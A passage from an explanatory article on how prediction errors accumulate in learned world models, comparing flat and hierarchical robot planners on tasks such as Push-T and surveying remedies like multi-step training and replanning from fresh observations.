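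Control engineers have a similar result that covers both levels and time. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call two systems approximately bisimilar if each can match the other's moves with outputs within ε and inputs within μ, failing at any step with probability at most ϱ. When one abstraction follows another, their values of ε, μ and ϱ each add.

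One of Saharsh and colleagues' applications is heating control for a ten-room building. If a first model tracks the building's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees and a second tracks the first to within 0.2, the second tracks the building to within 0.3. If the two matches fail with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 per step, the combined match fails with probability at most 0.003 per step, or about 14 percent over 50 steps. If matching never fails, the 0.3-degree bound holds indefinitely. To build such abstractions, they rely on a stability condition under which differences between starting states fade, much as they do when K is below 1.

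An extra level can also make decisions less reliable. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a hierarchy fails if either its upper or its lower level makes a mistake, and the mistakes are independent. If the upper level makes a mistake with probability 0.1 and the lower level with probability 0.2, the hierarchy fails with probability 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. In this model the hierarchy is never more reliable than the lower level alone, so any benefit must come from elsewhere, such as better value estimates.

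An upper level may help because it needs fewer steps. If K is 1, sixteen small steps can have an error of up to 16Δ, so a single jump has a better guarantee whenever its error is below 16Δ. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tested this with recordings of real robot arms. The lower level took up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, and the upper level took one. The lower level was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper level beyond 1.5 seconds.

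### Measured drift

These bounds describe worst cases, and K and Δ can't be determined from the average error on test recordings, so experimenters measure drift directly. Rao and colleagues divide the error of a rollout by the error of the same model under teacher forcing. A ratio of 1 means that feeding the model its own predictions does not increase its error.

They trained two kinds of drone model on 20,000 simulated ten-second flights. One predicted the drone's position, speed and orientation directly, and the other predicted a latent state. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio was about 2.4 for the direct model and 1.4 for the latent one. Between steps 30 and 60, the error added per step rose from about 0.14 to 0.23 for the direct model and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the latent one, so both models' total error grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. This growth need not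 be exponential, since a constant error in acceleration makes the position error grow with the square of time.

Rao and colleagues attribute the improvement to predicting in latent space, but their comparisons suggest that using the known laws of motion to translate latent states back into positions matters more. The direct model had an average position error of 8.80 metres. The latent model reduced this to 5.56 metres when a generic network did the translation, and to 1.43 metres with the physics-based translation. A latent model trained in a different way reached 1.53 metres with the same physics-based translation. Rao and colleagues did not test the direct model with it.

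*SmallWorlds* (2025) found that low short-term error does not reliably predict low error over long rollouts. MoSim, one of the four models it tested, had relatively low errors at first, but they then grew exponentially. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. We would expect this if different starting states of the real system converge over time.

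Errors in text-based models can persist. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers inserted a false fact into a model's description of a situation. When each predicted description became the input to the next prediction, the false fact kept affecting later predictions. Its effect faded in a version that reasoned about the whole period without feeding its predicted states back in. Both versions used the same underlying language model, data and training method, so the difference probably comes from the feedback.

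### Flat and hierarchical planners

Two groups compared flat and hierarchical planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* added an upper level to the model DINO-WM. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added one to a smaller model, LeWorldModel, without changing the lower level. The table gives success rates by the number of steps between start and goal in the original recording.

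| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, flat | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| DINO-WM, hierarchical | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| LeWorldModel, flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| LeWorldModel, hierarchical | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |

The extra level helped DINO-WM most on the longest tasks, but made LeWorldModel worse at every distance.

To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper level's predictions with intermediate goals from real recordings. With these goals, the lower level succeeded in 73.3 percent of the 50-step tasks, so it could follow good intermediate goals, but the upper level was not supplying them.

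The researchers then measured the upper level's squared errors over two jumps. This level describes the movements within each jump with a short code called a macro-action.

| How the upper level predicted | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded macro-actions, restarting from the true state | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Recorded macro-actions, continuing from its own prediction | 0.081 | 0.216 |
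| Macro-actions chosen by the planner | 0.347 | 0.011 |

Predicting the second jump from the model's own first prediction doubled that jump's error. The planner's choice of macro-actions increased error more, making the first prediction's error four times as large as with recorded macro-actions. The lower level had to aim for that first prediction, but the planner scored macro-actions only by how close the final prediction was to the goal. It therefore found macro-actions that made the final prediction look excellent, and these often lay outside the range in the training data.

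When Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training data, the hierarchical planner improved to 48.7 percent at 50 steps and 32.7 percent at 75. The successful DINO-WM planner also used training statistics to limit its search, which may partly explain why it did better, but it was also a larger model.

Less drift is therefore only part of why hierarchies help. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a real robot arm had to pick up a cup and place it somewhere else. The hierarchical planner succeeded in 70 percent of 50 trials and the flat one in none. The arm first has to move away from its goal, but the flat planner's search keeps choosing actions that bring it closer.

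A maze experiment in the same paper shows how much the size of the search matters. On the hardest mazes, the hierarchical planner succeeded 83 percent of the time and the flat planner 44 percent. When the upper level had to search over full lists of small actions instead of short learned codes, the hierarchical planner's success rate fell to 37 percent, below the flat planner's.

### Remedies

Engineers can train a model on its own outputs by running it for several steps and penalizing the error at each step, so that it learns from the states that occur in a rollout. Rao and colleagues did this over 20 steps. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared three training methods on 100-step rollouts of robot tasks. A model trained in the style of LeWorldModel produced severely corrupted predictions by the end. A model trained only on its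 own outputs did better, and a new method called Hierarchical Forcing preserved the most detail. The researchers judged the results from images of example rollouts, which is weaker evidence than a measured error.

Another approach is to predict many steps in one pass. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the Diffusion World Model, which does this, performed 44 percent better than one-step models on simulated walking and running tasks. If only the final reward matters, a model can skip the intermediate states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that a planner that predicts rewards directly, with an error of at most ε, loses at most 2ε compared with the best choice. Simulating H steps first can add at most 2H times the one-step simulation error to the loss. The direct bound doesn't contain H, but distant rewards may be harder to predict accurately.

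Some systems avoid long rollouts by starting many short ones from recorded states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) attributes this method to Janner and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019 to reduce accumulated error. But in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, longer rollouts produced better policies within the tested range, possibly because they reached a successful outcome more often and so gave the policy more to learn from.

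The design of the network can also limit drift. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, to a model that predicts the change from one state to the next. This limits the size of each predicted change, so the average predicted state can move away from its starting point at most in proportion to the number of steps. This proven limit rules out exponential growth, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate.

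Fresh observations limit the error most directly, because they replace the predicted state with a newly encoded one. With K = 1.1, a model that runs for 50 steps can be off by as much as 1,164Δ. If it restarts from a new observation every five steps, its predictions are off by at most 6.1Δ, apart from errors in the encoder. But the planner still has to look more than five steps ahead to choose its actions, so its plans may be poor.

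Caselli and colleagues tested how often the upper level should replan. The lower level always used fresh observations, but in one version the upper level chose all its intermediate goals at the start and kept them. At 50 steps, this raised the success rate from 48.7 to 64.0 percent, possibly because repeated replanning had interrupted plans that were already good. At 75 steps, it lowered the rate from 32.7 to 22.0 percent, because the upper level could no longer correct a bad prediction.
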